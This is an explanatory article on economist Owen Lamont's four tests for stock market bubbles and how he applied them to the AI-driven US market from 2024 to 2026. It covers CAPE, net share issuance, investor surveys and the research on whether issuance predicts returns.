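# Owen Lamont on the AI stock market: from "no bubble" to the "season of chaos" warning of June 2026

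## Owen Lamont and his four tests for a stock market bubble

Owen Lamont is an economist and portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management. In January 2026 he published *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, in which he called US stocks expensive but found no bubble. In June, after two chip makers' shares had each risen more than 75% in a month, he wrote that "the season of chaos is at hand". Fortune's business editor, Nick Lichtenberg, reported the warning in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm* (2026) and noted that Lamont still declined to give a verdict. In November Lamont came close to one, telling Lichtenberg for *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (2026) that there was a 70% chance the US market was already in an AI bubble.

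Lamont has a doctorate in economics from MIT and has taught at Chicago, Harvard, Yale and Princeton. He studies behavioural finance, or how investors' mistakes and habits of thought affect prices. He joined Acadian in 2023 and writes its blog, Owenomics. He set out his tests for a bubble there in March 2024, in *No we are not in a bubble yet*.

Lamont traces his outlook to two experiences of the 1990s. As a young finance professor at Chicago, he studied the record of prices, earnings and dividends, and concluded in about 1996 that US stocks were overvalued. Over the next few years the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, doubled, and the Nasdaq 100, which leans towards technology, tripled. He tells this story at his own expense in *The unholy trinity of bubbles*, and says he would not recommend the strategy. The leading journal in his field published his finding in 1998, about two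 years before the market peaked, so an investor who sold because of it would have waited a long time to be proved right.

The other experience was the dot-com boom and crash. In the mid-1990s Lamont thought that markets were mostly efficient, meaning that prices reflect what people can know about companies' worth. He told Fortune (2026) that what he saw next "really changed our view of whether the market is rational". He remembers finance professors at conferences in 1999 calling prices crazy. Some of his evidence came from research with the economist Richard Thaler on technology companies that had sold part of a subsidiary to the public. About 40% of the shares in the overpriced subsidiaries changed hands every day, so the typical buyer held them for less than a week. He admits in *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* that he still avoided the word "bubble" in print in 2000.

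### Shares, indices and CAPE

A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits. Its price depends on how large investors expect those profits to be and on what they expect someone else to pay for the share later. That expected resale price can differ from what the expected profits would justify, and the argument over bubbles is about this difference.

A stock index tracks the combined value of a list of stocks. In the S&P 500, as in most broad indices, a company's weight is its share of the list's total market value. If a company with a weight of 1% rises by 50%, it adds half a percentage point to the index's return, while the same rise in a company with a weight of 7% adds three and a half points. Lamont asks whether the whole US market, weighted this way, is in a bubble, so a few absurdly priced small stocks are not enough to answer that question.

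The number of shares in the market also changes. In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Acadian Asset Management's *Waiting for the IPO wave* gives the example of Airbnb, which closed its first day of trading in December 2020 at $144.71. Three years later the price was $142.91, while the S&P 500 had gained more than 25%. In a buyback, a company spends cash on its own shares, leaving fewer for other investors. Lamont reads both as a sign of what insiders think. In *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, he argues that the chip maker Nvidia should buy back its stock if its chief executive believes it is cheap, and sell more if he believes it is expensive. Lamont acknowledges that the inference is imperfect, because companies also have other reasons to raise or return cash.

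To judge whether prices are high, Lamont often uses the cyclically adjusted price/earnings ratio, or CAPE, which the Yale economist Robert Shiller popularised in the late 1990s:

CAPE = price of the index ÷ average of its inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years

CAPE averages profits over a decade because one year's profits can mislead. Japan's ordinary price/earnings ratio passed 120 in 2000 because earnings collapsed, not because prices surged. A CAPE of 40 means investors pay $40 for each dollar of average annual profit over the decade. In *Global Value* (2012), the fund manager Mebane Faber put the average CAPE for US stocks between 1881 and 2011 at about 16.

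Lamont gave Fortune three CAPE ratios for reference: 45 at the dot-com peak, 40 in January 2026, and over 90 in Japan in the late 1980s. Other sources support the two American figures. Faber also puts the dot-com peak at 45, at the end of 1999. For early 2026, Econbrowser's *SP500 CAPE at 40* (2026) gives the same figure as Lamont, and the *Shiller Quarterly Market Forecast 1Q2026* (2026) gives 39.9.

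The figures for Japan are less consistent. In his January 2026 article Lamont put its 1989 CAPE at about 80, and that lower number also appears later in the Fortune interview. The gap seems to come from differences between data sources. Faber shows a Japanese peak of 94.25, while Siblis Research's *Japan (Nikkei 225) P/E & CAPE Ratio* (2026) has a peak just above 77, at the end of 1989. On either series, Japan at its peak was about twice as expensive as the United States was in January 2026, or more, so Lamont's point holds.

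CAPE has limits as a warning. Faber sorted the year-ends from 1881 to 2011 by CAPE and found that, over the next decade, US stocks returned 8.1% a year after inflation when the ratio was between 10 and 15, but lost 3.5% a year when it was between 40 and 50. However, the top bracket contains only one of the 131 year-ends. Siblis Research adds that CAPE doesn't distinguish a cycle from a decade of real growth. If profits have grown fast, their ten-year average is far below current earnings, and CAPE looks high for that reason alone.

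### What counts as a bubble

The Nobel laureate Eugene Fama has complained that "bubble" has no meaning and that people apply it to any price that rose and then fell. Lamont agrees that people use the word loosely, but he defines a bubble as a self-sustaining rise in prices that leads to speculative trading of an obviously overvalued asset. Each part is necessary. Unusually many people in the market must think that prices are too high. Earlier gains must lead to further gains, because investors expect them to continue, newcomers arrive and optimistic stories spread. Trading must also be heavy, as people buy what they believe is overpriced in the hope of selling it quickly to someone else.

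This rules out much of what people call bubbles. A price that soars and then crashes may have followed the news both up and down. A price that doubles in a day is not a bubble either, and Lamont notes that the Chinese market did this in May 1992. He also distinguishes a bubble from a boom, in which prices rise along with profits and revenue. A boom becomes a bubble when prices become unreasonable and many buyers know it.

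A bubble also does not have to end in a crash. Lamont says overvalued assets do badly on average, but any one of them may do well by luck. So neither a later fall nor a calm year would prove whether he was right about a bubble, and one has to look for the signs while prices are still high.

Lamont's definition of a bubble excludes overbuilding, and this is the exclusion that matters most for AI. Many people say "AI bubble" when they mean that companies are spending too much on data centres. Lamont told Fortune that such overspending was quite plausible but did not make the companies' shares overvalued. He uses the term to mean a bubble in share prices that AI breakthroughs have set off. He does, however, count heavy capital spending as one indicator of an overvalued market.

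### The Four Horsemen

Lamont calls his tests the Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse. The table gives each with a sign from the two recent US episodes that he counts as bubbles. He tabulated the CAPE readings in *Getting bubbly* (2024) and the survey answers in *Are we in a bubble?*

| Test | What Lamont asks | 1999–2000 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Are prices unreasonably high by historical norms and in the opinion of experts? | CAPE of 43.8 in July 1999 | CAPE of 38.6 in November 2021 |
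| Bubble beliefs | Do unusually many market participants call prices too high but expect them to rise further? | April 2000: 72% of individual investors called stocks too high, 76% expected a rise | June 2021: 71% and 70% |
| Issuance | Are existing companies and new ones selling unusually large amounts of stock, and buying back unusually little? | More than 400 IPOs in 1999 | A flood of SPACs, shell companies that list first and look for a business to merge with later |
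| Inflows | Are unusually many new participants entering the market? | Massive flows into stock funds | Individuals buying stocks and options directly |

Lamont's four tests only partly match his definition of a bubble. The definition requires heavy trading ("No volume, no bubble", he writes), but none of the tests measures it. One test is issuance, which is not part of the definition. Lamont uses it as evidence because he thinks companies know their own worth and sell shares when the price is well above it. Issuance later came to outweigh the other three tests.

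To judge overvaluation, Lamont relies on ratios such as CAPE and on the opinions of academic economists, whom he regards as expert, disinterested and fallible. He excludes brokers and investment bankers because they earn more when prices and trading volumes are high. In *Are we in a bubble?* he nominates sixteen economists to an imaginary Flagrantly Overvalued Market Committee, which shares its initials with the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Its members include Shiller, who often finds prices too high, and Jeremy Siegel of Wharton, who seldom does.

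Bubble beliefs, unlike overvaluation itself, concern what ordinary participants think, whether or not they are right. In September 1989 Japanese stocks were extremely expensive, but only 29% of Japanese institutional investors in a Yale survey called them overvalued, while 92% expected a rise. By March 1990 the figures were 70% and 90%, which add up to 160%, so at least 60% of respondents held both views at once. They were right that stocks were overvalued, but the rise they expected did not come. The Nikkei index had lost 47% by July 1992 and did not regain its March 1990 level until 2023.

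The same arithmetic gives at least 48% of American individual investors in April 2000 and at least 41% in June 2021, but only 18% in an average year between 1998 and 2023. Nearly all of the difference comes from the question about value. The share of investors who expect a rise averages 75%, and it was also 75% in May 2009, just after the market hit bottom. So Lamont based his threshold on the value question alone, requiring at least 65% of investors to say that prices are too high. He concedes that the survey can mislead, and the share who said prices were too high reached 63% in July 2017.

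Lamont has not always measured issuance the same way, though it looks like the most exact of the four tests. In March 2024, the test required a year in which companies raise more cash from shareholders than they pay out to them, dividends included. His January 2026 figures compare stock sales with buybacks only, which makes the test easier to pass. Lamont wrote that, on this later measure, net issuance exceeded 5% of total market value at the peak in 2000 and 2% in 2021. *The smart money is selling equity*, his November 2026 note for Acadian Asset Management, puts the 2021 peak above 3.1%, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure.

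Lamont admits that inflows are the vaguest test, because new money enters the market in a different way each time. Inflows are also tied to issuance. When companies as a group sell stock, someone must buy it, and in a bubble he expects the buyers to be newcomers. If both signs appear together, they are therefore not quite independent evidence.

Lamont's choice of 2021 as a reference case is open to dispute. He calls his view of that year "less widely held", and Shiller did not share it. In March 2021 Shiller thought stocks were expensive by past standards but in some ways more attractive than bonds. The comparison uses the excess CAPE yield, which is the inverse of CAPE minus the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year government bonds. In July 1999 it was −0.5%, meaning bonds offered more than stocks. In November 2021, with interest rates very low, it was 3.1%. Lamont grants that his case for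 2021 rests mostly on the other three tests. He can also cite Jeffrey Frankel of Harvard, who in the summer of 2021 rated his worry about bursting asset bubbles at nine out of ten. If Shiller is right, 1999–2000 is the only recent American bubble against which to check the tests.

Lamont does not claim that his tests are the only ones or the best, and he is unsure whether a bubble needs all four. He wrote in March 2024 that one is surely not enough. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many banks cut their buybacks and sold new stock, in some cases because regulators forced them to. Issuance was high, but share prices were low and the banks needed the cash.

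## March 2024 to November 2025: why company share sales became the deciding test

Lamont applied his four tests to the US market three times in 2024. Each time he found no bubble, but his answers went from "not even close" in March to "near" in November.

| | March 2024 | July 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Faint signs | CAPE of 35.5, experts divided | "Maybe, yes" |
| Bubble beliefs | No: 47% of individual investors called stocks too high | Emerging: 61% | Yes: 71.5% |
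| Issuance | No | No | "No, not yet" |
| Inflows | No | Little sign | Unsure, some anecdotes |
| Lamont's verdict | "Not even close" to a bubble | "Getting close" | Near, "but not here yet" |

In March Lamont thought that prices would have to rise another 50% to 100% before eminent professors called the market overvalued, but he still saw a higher risk of a bubble than usual. The US had three bubbles in a century (1929, 2000 and 2021), which implies a 15% chance of one in any five years. He guessed that excitement about AI had doubled or tripled that chance, to between 30% and 45%. In *Scenes from a bubble*, Lamont had already imagined the signs of a bubble, with AI companies rushing to go public under silly names and a brother-in-law who thought it idiotic to sell his shares in his AI employer after they had tripled.

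A follow-up post added the volatility of prices to the list of symptoms, including return dispersion, which is how widely the returns of individual stocks are spread around the market's return. Lamont wrote that dispersion increased in 2000 and 2021 because some kinds of stock rose far more than others. In June 2026, in Acadian Asset Management's *The whirlwind is upon us*, he recalled that he had seen no bubble in March 2024 "because dispersion was low". But the 2024 post gives no figure for dispersion, and his verdict there mentions only the volatility of the market as a whole, which he called modest. Dispersion can be high even when market volatility is modest, because large moves in single stocks may cancel out in an index.

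By July the case for overvaluation was stronger but still mixed. CAPE had been higher only around the bubbles of 1999 and 2021. Compared with bonds, stocks looked less attractive than in 2021 but more attractive than in July 1999. Lamont found public statements by two members of his imaginary committee of economists, and neither pointed to a bubble. Aswath Damodaran expected stocks to beat Treasury bills by 4.1% a year, about twice his estimates for 1999, and Robin Greenwood thought that prices had not risen fast enough to be frothy. In private, however, almost all the academic economists Lamont asked that month called the market overvalued. He attributed the difference to the slow pace of research, though an informal poll of colleagues is weak evidence. He guessed that the market resembled that of 1997, not 1999.

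The survey of individual investors moved most. In *Bubble beliefs*, Lamont reported that 71.5% of respondents called stocks too high in October 2024, the second-largest share on record after April 2000. Because 69.2% expected prices to rise, at least 40.7% must have held both views. He scored each month on a scale from zero to one, where one means that everybody holds both views. The survey figures give 0.74 for April 2000, 0.71 for June 2021 and 0.70 for October 2024, compared with 0.57 for the survey's long-run averages. The Irish Times noted in *Bubble beliefs are growing in the stock market* (2024) that the S&P 500 was heading for a second consecutive annual gain of more than 20%. Two such gains in a row had last occurred in 1998–99.

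Lamont pointed out that such beliefs can be rational. In October 2024, David Kostin of Goldman Sachs forecast that the S&P 500 would rise 9.5% in a year. Less than two weeks later, he forecast that it would return only 3% a year over a decade. Both forecasts could be right, but investors cannot hold such views forever, because the bad years they expect must eventually come.

Issuance was now the only test to which Lamont gave a plain no. A year later, in *Bubble Watch, Part 2*, he wrote that he saw many signs of speculative excess but doubted there was a bubble because companies were not selling stock. He called issuance his most reliable indicator because it is easy to measure and has a strong basis in theory and a good historical record. In January 2026 it was still his main reason for saying there was no bubble.

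### Why companies might be the smart money

Lamont divides traders into smart money, who use all available information to make a profit, and dumb money, which is everyone else, including index funds and small investors who trade for fun. He argues that companies are traders too, and perhaps the best ones, though most people would think of hedge funds as the smart money and companies as the things that both groups trade.

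He explains their advantage with an imaginary company that owns 100 carrots worth $1 each and has 100 shares, so each share is worth $1. Enthusiasts bid the price up to $2. The company sells them 100 new shares for $200 and buys 200 more carrots. It now has 300 carrots and 200 shares, so each share is worth $1.50. The old shareholders have gained 50 cents a share at the enthusiasts' expense. If gloomy investors instead push the price down to 50 cents, the company can sell 25 carrots and buy back 50 shares. That leaves 75 carrots for 50 shares, so each share is again worth $1.50.

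Lamont gives an example of each kind. In 2025 investors were paying about $2 for every $1 of Bitcoin held by some listed companies, which therefore sold more shares. In 2022 the Dutch company Prosus owned $134 billion of shares in the Chinese company Tencent, more than Prosus's own market value. Prosus sold some of its Tencent shares to buy back its own stock.

Lamont agrees that managers know more about their company than outsiders do, but he doesn't think this is the main reason they time share sales well. A share sale is public, and the price usually falls on the news. If the new price reflected everything the sale revealed, later returns would be normal, but shares of companies that issue stock tend to do badly for years.

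He puts more weight on companies' ability to wait. Short sellers bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares. One who sells 10 million GameStop shares at $4 loses $3 billion if the price reaches $304, and may be ruined. A finance chief who issues 10 million shares at $4 may regret it, but the company records no loss. When small investors drove GameStop above $300 in January 2021, the short sellers fled. GameStop, which had been buying back stock at about $4 in 2020, sold shares during the boom.

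However, GameStop increased its share count by only about 9%, from about 70 million at the end of 2020 to 76 million a year later, although its price had risen more than fifteenfold at its height. Lamont blames regulatory obstacles to issuing stock quickly. In earlier research with Andrea Frazzini, he found that companies issued about $3 billion of stock for every $10 billion that flowed in through mutual funds. So companies may recognise overpricing and still correct only part of it.

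To compare the AI boom with the dot-com bubble, Lamont looked at whether the five largest US companies had more shares than a year earlier. All five did in December 1999, while in November 2025 one had more and four had fewer. He trusts these counts more than what executives say, because in a survey in 2000 more than 80% of finance chiefs claimed their stock was undervalued. But if those finance chiefs meant what they said, many companies sold stock at the top of the bubble for reasons other than its price, which is a problem for his argument.

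### How Lamont measures net issuance

For a single company, it is enough to follow the number of shares, adjusted for stock splits. For the whole market, Lamont uses a formula he takes from the economists Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal:

Net issuance = market value at the end of the month − market value a month earlier × (1 + price return)

The price return leaves out dividends. The term after the minus sign is what the market would be worth if the supply of shares had not changed. Suppose stocks are worth $50 trillion and prices rise 2% in a month. With no change in the supply of shares, the market would be worth $51 trillion. If it is worth $50.95 trillion instead, then $50 billion of stock has disappeared, and net issuance is −$50 billion.

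This measure counts all stock that enters or leaves the market. IPOs, later share offerings and stock awards to staff add to the total, while buybacks and cash takeovers reduce it. Twitter added to it by going public in 2013 and reduced it by going private in 2022. An IPO counts at the company's full market value, not the amount raised. A company that sells $10 billion of stock in its IPO and ends the month worth $100 billion adds $100 billion.

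Mergers paid for in stock have almost no effect on Lamont's total. The buyer creates new shares and gives them to the other company's shareholders to replace their old ones. The market is worth the same as before unless the combined value of the two companies changes. America Online's merger with Time Warner, announced in 2000, was a sign that America Online's stock was overpriced, but it left Lamont's total roughly unchanged.

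Lamont acknowledges this, and the treatment is right for measuring cash flows between companies and investors. But it misses a lot as a test of what managers think of their stock. Lamont cites research by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, who found that stock-financed mergers were the largest source of issuance by individual companies, ahead of executive pay. If overpriced companies mainly used their shares to buy other listed companies, the market-wide figure could stay low.

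To compare periods, Lamont adds up twelve months of net issuance and divides the sum by the market's current value. In September 2025 the result was −0.9%, meaning companies had bought back more stock than they sold. Dividends came to another 1.2%, so shareholders received 2.1% in total.

Lamont explains in an endnote that the "trillion reasons" in the title of his November 2025 post refer to Morningstar's figure of $1 trillion for a year of gross buybacks, which doesn't subtract the stock that companies issued. If the market was worth about $60 trillion, 0.9% of it would be only $540 billion, a little more than half as much.

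The −0.9% figure was close to the average since 2005, which is about −1%. Lamont describes these two decades as a time when profitable companies returned cash to their shareholders. The figure is good evidence that no wave of selling had begun, but much weaker evidence that managers thought their shares were cheap, since companies were buying them back at about the usual pace.

### The evidence that issuance predicts returns

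The best-known study of the whole market is Baker and Wurgler's *The Equity Share in New Issues and Aggregate Stock Returns*. For each year from 1927 to 1996, they calculated stock's share of the total value of new stock and bonds issued by US companies. In a typical year it was 21%. They then compared this equity share with the inflation-adjusted return on US stocks the following year.

Stocks returned an average of 14% in the year after the equity share was in its lowest quartile, below 14%, and lost an average of 6% after it was in its highest, above 27%. An increase of one standard deviation, or eleven percentage points, went with a return about seven points lower. The relationship was about equally strong in both halves of the period. The equity share explained only 12% of the variation in annual returns, but that is a lot for a stock market forecast, and three times as much as the dividend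 yield or the ratio of companies' book value to their market value explained.

The result supports Lamont's reasoning more directly than it supports his measure. Baker and Wurgler's ratio, the equity share, falls when companies borrow more, even if they sell as much stock as before. They also tested new stock divided by the market's value, which is closer to what Lamont uses. That measure predicted returns on its own, but added no significant predictive power once they included the equity share.

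Subtracting buybacks hardly changed their main result. They also ran a check using net figures for 1946 to 1996. Companies bought back or retired more stock than they issued in 14 of those 51 years, and because the ratio makes no sense when new stock is negative, they set it to zero for those years. The check therefore can't show whether a net figure of −2% is a better sign than one of −0.5%, which matters because net issuance has mostly been negative since 2005.

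In *Characteristic Timing* (2010), Greenwood and Hanson compared issuers, whose share count had grown by more than 10% in a year, with firms whose count had shrunk by more than 0.5%. When the issuers were unusually large, for example, Greenwood and Hanson tested whether large companies in general did badly afterwards. They did this for eleven traits, using returns from 1963 to 2007, and ran a separate test for industries.

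The study's most useful tests exclude the returns of the issuers and repurchasers themselves. After 1973, high values of a trait among issuers were still followed by low returns for other companies with that trait in nine of eleven cases, though only five were at least marginally significant. In the industry test, an increase of one standard deviation in an industry's net issuance went with returns 1.33% a year lower for its non-issuers. A manager's private information about one company can hardly explain poor returns at its competitors, so this supports Lamont's view that inside information is not the main explanation. Greenwood and Hanson conclude that companies exploit the mispricing of whole groups of stocks.

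These are relative returns, however. They suggest that AI stocks would probably do worse than others if AI companies issued a lot of stock, but they don't show whether the market as a whole is too expensive. Greenwood and Hanson also cite one study in which share issuance did not predict individual companies' returns before 1970, and another in which it did not do so before 1963.

Lamont also cites a later study of individual stocks by Kent Daniel, David Hirshleifer and Lin Sun. Their two-signal model, which uses net issuance as its long-term signal, predicted returns at least as well as more complicated models. Lamont writes that if he could use only one signal for long-term returns, he would choose issuance.

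### Objections to the forecasting record

Butler, Grullon and Weston (2005), in *Can Managers Forecast Aggregate Market Returns?*, argued that the market-timing skill Baker and Wurgler had attributed to managers was a statistical illusion. If managers cannot forecast anything but sell more stock after prices rise, their heaviest selling in any limited period will fall near the peak. Prices always fall after the peak, so in hindsight managers seem to have predicted the decline.

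The illusion is real but appears to be small. In *Predicting Returns with Managerial Decision Variables*, Baker, Taliaferro and Wurgler (2006) simulated 50,000 histories in which issuance reacted to returns as it did in the actual data but had no power to predict them. The bias accounted for less than 2% of the effect. Even when they made issuance move in perfect step with returns, about 88% of the effect remained. They also complained that their critics had removed from the data only the crash years that followed a high equity share.

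That is a fair complaint about the method, since nobody could have picked out those years in advance. But the effect did weaken without them, and in the original study it depended on few episodes. Baker and Wurgler's model forecast a loss for just six of the 70 years. Stocks fell in three of them, by 15% in 1929 and 24% in 1930, both during the same crash, and by less than 1% in 1984. They rose in the other three, by 2% in 1934, 16% in 1982 and 18% in 1983.

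A harder test is whether investors could have used such signals with only the data available at the time. Goyal and Welch tried a range of popular predictors, including net issuance, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, an early version of the research from which Lamont takes his formula. They found that none would have helped. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) repeated the exercise for 46 predictors, with data to the end of 2021, in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*. They found that only a few still performed reasonably well.

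Lamont can answer that he uses issuance to recognise extremes, not to forecast next year's return. Ordinary years tell us little about extremes. His own evidence is a chart of net issuance from 1927 to 2025, on which he sees peaks in 1929 and 2000 and a smaller one in 2021. He also cites older and foreign cases. Promoters founded more than 190 companies during the South Sea Bubble of 1720, and only four survived. In Britain, more than 600 bicycle companies appeared between 1895 and 1897, and in Japan issuance peaked along with share prices in 1989. Where companies are free to issue stock, Lamont knows of no case of outrageously high prices without a wave of issuance.

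Lamont's list starts from known bubbles and looks for issuance, so it can't show how often heavy issuance occurs without a bubble. Baker and Wurgler record peaks in new stock in 1971, 1983 and 1986, none of which is on his list. Measuring new stock against the market's value helps to separate the cases. It came to 11.6% in 1929, compared with 2.3% in 1993, another record year in dollars. But that leaves Lamont with two widely accepted American examples in a century, plus the disputed one of 2021.

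### Other reasons to sell or buy stock

Companies often sell stock because they need the money, as banks did after 2008. Lamont could rule out a bubble then because share prices were low. A boom is harder to judge, because a company that needs cash for new factories or data centres may issue stock at a high price without thinking it is overpriced.

Baker and Wurgler tested a version of this objection. If companies sold stock mainly because they had good uses for the money, heavy investment should also have preceded low returns. They found almost no such link, and the equity share predicted returns just as well after they accounted for investment. They also found no clear evidence that stock issued in years of low investment, when companies needed less cash, predicted lower returns than stock issued in years of high investment. On this evidence, a wave of share sales to pay for AI equipment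 would still be a warning of low returns.

Many companies buy back stock to offset the shares they award to employees, so these buybacks are weak evidence that they think the price is low. The awards and the buybacks cancel out in Lamont's net measure, but the trillion dollars of gross buybacks includes these buybacks in full.

Buybacks with borrowed money are harder to interpret. A company may borrow to buy its own shares because credit is cheap, even if it thinks the shares are fully priced. Baker and Wurgler note that net issuance was negative for most of the 1980s, when companies bought back stock and borrowed to make acquisitions. In their data, good returns tended to follow when companies preferred debt to stock, which favours Lamont's reading. But his measure counts a buyback the same way whether the company uses profits or a loan, and he does not discuss the difference in his two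 posts on issuance.

In Acadian Asset Management's *Bubble Watch, Part 3*, Lamont responded to people who compared AI companies with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. He found that AI companies resembled neither Enron nor the wildly overpriced Cisco of 2000. If there was a bubble, he wrote, it was "a different animal from the tech-stock bubble". This concession is significant because a different kind of bubble might not come with the same wave of share sales.

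### A late signal

Companies take time to respond to high share prices. Pets.com, a well-known dot-com failure, was founded in February 1999 and went public a year later, just before the market peaked. Lamont thinks such delays help explain how bubbles end. Optimists push up prices, companies gradually issue more stock, and prices fall once the optimists have bought as much as they want. In July 2024 he conceded that a wave of AI share offerings might still be coming.

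However, if new stock helps to end a bubble, little of it may appear while the bubble is growing. By Lamont's figures, net issuance over the previous twelve months was slightly negative in March 1999 and 5% of the market's value a year later, when the market peaked. An investor who used his deciding test in March 1999 would have found no bubble, although CAPE was already close to its record.

Lamont used the same figures in November 2025 to warn that the market could change "pretty fast". Negative net issuance was a reason to think the market had not reached the last stage of a bubble, but it gave little assurance about the following year. By November 2026 he was reporting that companies had become net sellers of shares.

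## December 2025 to February 2026: the case that there was no AI bubble

By December 2025 three of the four tests pointed to a bubble, but Lamont still said there was none. He explained why in January 2026 in *We are Not in an AI Bubble*. The US had an AI boom, he wrote, but companies were buying stock, whereas in a bubble they would be selling it.

| Test | Lamont's answer | Evidence from late 2025 | Around the peak in 2000 |
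|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | "Plausibly present" | Stocks expected to return 1.6 to 2.6 points a year more than bonds | Zero or negative |
| Bubble beliefs | Present | 67% in a survey of traders called the market overvalued | 72% in a different survey |
| Issuance | Not present | Net issuance of −0.9% of market value | More than 5% |
| Inflows | Present | In a year, foreigners bought about 1% of all US shares | Massive flows into stock funds |

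### Overvaluation and the excess CAPE yield

US stocks were almost as expensive as at the dot-com peak. CAPE was about 40. The forward price/earnings ratio, which compares prices with the profits analysts expect over the coming year, was 22 in January 2026. Econbrowser puts its peak before 2000 at 24. Lamont still thought the case for overvaluation was not a "slam-dunk", partly because stocks looked better than bonds.

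High stock prices are easier to justify when bonds pay little, since investors have to put their money somewhere. Shiller (2020) and his co-authors used this idea to explain why stock markets had not collapsed in the pandemic. They called their measure the excess CAPE yield:

Excess CAPE yield = 1 ÷ CAPE − real yield on ten-year Treasury bonds

The first term is the average annual profit behind each dollar of stock, and "real" means after inflation. Farran (2026) reports in *Stocks seem expensive* that in early January 2026, CAPE was 39 and the real bond yield was about 0.9%. The first term was therefore about 2.6% (1 ÷ 39), and the excess CAPE yield was 1.7%. In nearly 150 years, the excess CAPE yield has turned negative only twice, before the crash of 1929 and before the dot-com bust.

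Lamont used this measure together with a similar one that replaces CAPE with the forward price/earnings ratio. In late 2025, the two measures gave an equity premium of between 1.6% and 2.6%, which is the extra return investors could expect from stocks over bonds. During the dot-com bubble the premium had been zero or negative. Investors could expect at least as much from government bonds as from stocks, with far less risk, so they had little reason to buy stocks except in the hope of selling them at a higher price. Lamont thought the late-2025 premium was low and a reason to own fewer US stocks, but it did not "scream 'bubble'" to him.

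However, most of the improvement since the dot-com years came from lower real bond yields. In July 1999 CAPE was 43.8 and the excess CAPE yield was −0.5%, which implies a real bond yield of 2.8%. By January 2026 the excess yield was 2.2 percentage points higher. The fall in real bond yields accounts for about 1.9 of those points, and cheaper stocks for only about 0.3.

The result also depends on how one measures the real bond yield. Shiller subtracts the average inflation of the past ten years. Farran prefers the yield on inflation-protected Treasury bonds, which reflects the inflation investors expect. Using it cuts the excess CAPE yield from 1.7% to 0.6%, which makes stocks look barely better than bonds. They still look better than they did just before 2000, when the real yield was about 1.8 points higher by Econbrowser's estimate.

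Lamont counts 2021 as a bubble, yet the excess CAPE yield was then well above its January 2026 level, so by his own reckoning a positive excess yield cannot rule out a bubble.

He also looked at what economists were saying. In February 1989 Kenneth French and James Poterba argued in a paper that Japanese stock prices were too high. In March 2000 the Nobel laureate Franco Modigliani told the New York Times that US stocks were in a bubble. Lamont knew of no similar public statement by a respected financial economist in 2025. Of the members of his imaginary committee, Siegel said in August that valuations were "hardly bubble territory", and Damodaran put the equity premium at 4% to 6% in December.

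Many economists told Lamont privately that they wondered whether there was a bubble, but few were sure. More had seemed sure of a bubble in stocks in 2000 and in houses in 2006. In July 2024, he had reported that almost all the economists he asked called the market overvalued, which is a weaker claim than calling it a bubble.

### Bubble beliefs and new money

Investors had fewer doubts than economists did. Lamont's evidence on bubble beliefs was the Yale survey of October 2024, by then more than a year old, and two newer surveys.

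One of them is the source of the 67%. Lamont described the respondents as individual investors, but Charles Schwab's *Q4 2025 Trader Client Sentiment Survey* (2025) covers only clients who actively trade shares, options, futures or currencies. According to PLANADVISER's *Charles Schwab Traders Stay Bullish, but Anticipate Stagflation* (2025), it surveyed 1,070 clients, and 57% were optimistic about the market. By the arithmetic Lamont applies to the Yale survey, at least 24% must have been optimistic while also calling the market overvalued, compared with at least 48% in the Yale survey in April 2000. The comparison is rough, because Schwab asked about the coming quarter and Yale about a longer period. But on its own the Schwab survey is weak evidence of bubble beliefs, and the share calling the market overvalued fell to 58% in Charles Schwab's *Despite decline in sentiment, most traders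 still plan to buy the dip* (2026).

The other survey is Bank of America's monthly poll of professional fund managers. The DESK's *Investor Demand* reported that in November 2025 a record 63% of them called global stocks overvalued and 53% thought AI stocks were in a bubble. Fortune (2025) added that, for the first time in two decades, fund managers as a group thought companies were investing too much. This survey supports Lamont's answer better, though neither percentage shows how many managers expected prices to keep rising, which is the other half of his test.

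Some investors, including Cathie Wood of the fund manager ARK, were reassured that so many people feared a bubble. Lamont replied that people had argued about speculation just as loudly in 1720, 1929 and 1999. He also wrote that 91% of fund managers said in August 2025 that US stocks were in a bubble. But Bloomberg's *BofA Says Record Number of Investors See Stocks Overvalued* (2025) reports that they called the stocks overvalued, which is a weaker claim, and Lamont insists on the difference elsewhere. He ended with a rule of thumb that anyone who has to ask is "probably in a bubble or at least getting close", though he said in the same piece that the market was not yet in one.

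The evidence of new money was clearer. Foreigners' net purchases over the previous year came to about 1% of all US shares, and South Koreans accounted for 9% of the foreign inflow. Lamont expected small Korean investors to be "right at the center" of any full-blown bubble. Americans also moved more money from bank accounts to brokerage accounts in March 2025 than in February 2021, and put much of it into leveraged funds, which multiply the daily gains and losses of a stock or an index.

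In 2000 companies sold shares to the newcomers, but this time the foreign buyers got their shares from other American investors. Lamont valued US common stock at about $65 trillion, so the foreign purchases were worth roughly $650 billion. Companies also bought about $500 billion of stock, net. Other American investors must therefore have sold more than $1 trillion of stock to the two groups combined.

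### Why three tests out of four were not enough

Lamont had never set a rule for combining his four tests. Counted equally, they favored a bubble by three to one. But he gave more weight to overvaluation and issuance because they are easier to measure and to compare across time. Overvaluation was "a weak yes" and issuance "a firm no", so he concluded that there was no bubble.

Lamont's conclusion that there was no bubble depends on his judgement that issuance matters most. He had already called it his most reliable indicator in November. An investor who trusted surveys more than issuance could have concluded from the same four answers that there was a bubble.

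To judge how close the market was to a bubble, Lamont also plotted CAPE against net issuance for every month since January 1990. In March 2000, the worst time to buy, CAPE was high and companies were selling large amounts of their own shares. In March 2009, the best time, CAPE was low and companies were buying their shares back. He judged that November 2025 was "not that far from March 2000".

That is true of prices but not of issuance. For net issuance to reach 5% of market value in a year, companies would have had to sell about $3.4 trillion more stock than they bought back. The Irish Times' *A $350bn Anthropic IPO doesn't make this a bubble* (2025) used Lamont's research to explain why a listing of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, need not mean a return to 1999. If Anthropic had listed at that valuation, net issuance would still have been negative, at about −0.2%.

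### The missing IPOs

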